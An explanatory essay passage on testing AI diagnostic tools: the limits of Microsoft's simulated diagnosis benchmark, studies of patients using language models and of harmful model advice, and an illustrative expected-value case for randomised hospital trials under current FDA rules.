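Simulation still leaves out much of a doctor's job. In Microsoft's first version of the test, from 2025, a language model answered questions from the written case and made up plausible results for tests that the case did not mention. Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and describe pain vaguely. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time with a full history but 30% when the patient leaves out a key fact. If that happens in a quarter of cases, its accuracy falls to 67.5%. (These figures are illustrative, and doctors' accuracy would fall too.)

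Researchers at Oxford tested language models with 1,298 members of the public, using written medical scenarios. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them. The models date from 2024, and a doctor would ask better questions than a member of the public, but the size of the drop shows why testing a model without real users is incomplete.

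A patient can also be treated badly after a correct diagnosis. In NOHARM, a study released in December 2025, specialists judged the advice of 31 language models on 100 real requests from primary-care doctors. Models gave advice that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Omissions, such as failing to recommend an urgent test, accounted for 76.6% of the errors. But the best models gave safer advice than generalist physicians. The specialists judged possible harm and did not track what happened to patients, but both this study and Microsoft's suggest that good systems could prevent some mistakes by doctors.

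### The cost of waiting

If MAI-DxO's advantage over doctors holds in hospitals, every month without it means missed diagnoses that it could have prevented. Regulators see this harm less clearly than harm from a device they authorised, because nobody reports an injury as the result of software the hospital did not have. However, MAI-DxO's lead in simulation does not show how many diagnoses are missed without it, because doctors in hospitals can examine patients, consult colleagues and change their minds the next day.

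Suppose there is an 80% chance that a system would prevent 100 serious errors a year in a group of hospitals, and a 20% chance that it would cause 200. The table gives the expected number of errors prevented over three years.

| Policy | Errors prevented |
|---|---|
| Wait without collecting evidence | 0 |
| Release to everyone, with any harm unnoticed | 120 |
| Give it to a random half of patients for a year, then release or withdraw it | 180 |
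| Release to everyone, and withdraw it after a year if it does harm | 200 |

Waiting is the worst of the four policies. A trial is better than immediate release if hospitals would not notice the harm without a comparison group. Hospitals would often not notice missed diagnoses, because patients may go elsewhere or learn of the mistake months later. This favours a randomised trial like MASAI. Doctors would form their own opinion before seeing the system's advice, and researchers would count delayed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and deaths.

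Current rules might not require such a trial. The FDA might not actively enforce its rules on software that suggests diagnoses from written notes in non-urgent cases, if doctors can review the software's reasons. The same software would probably be a regulated device in an emergency department, where Microsoft's more typical cases are set, because doctors there have little time to check it.
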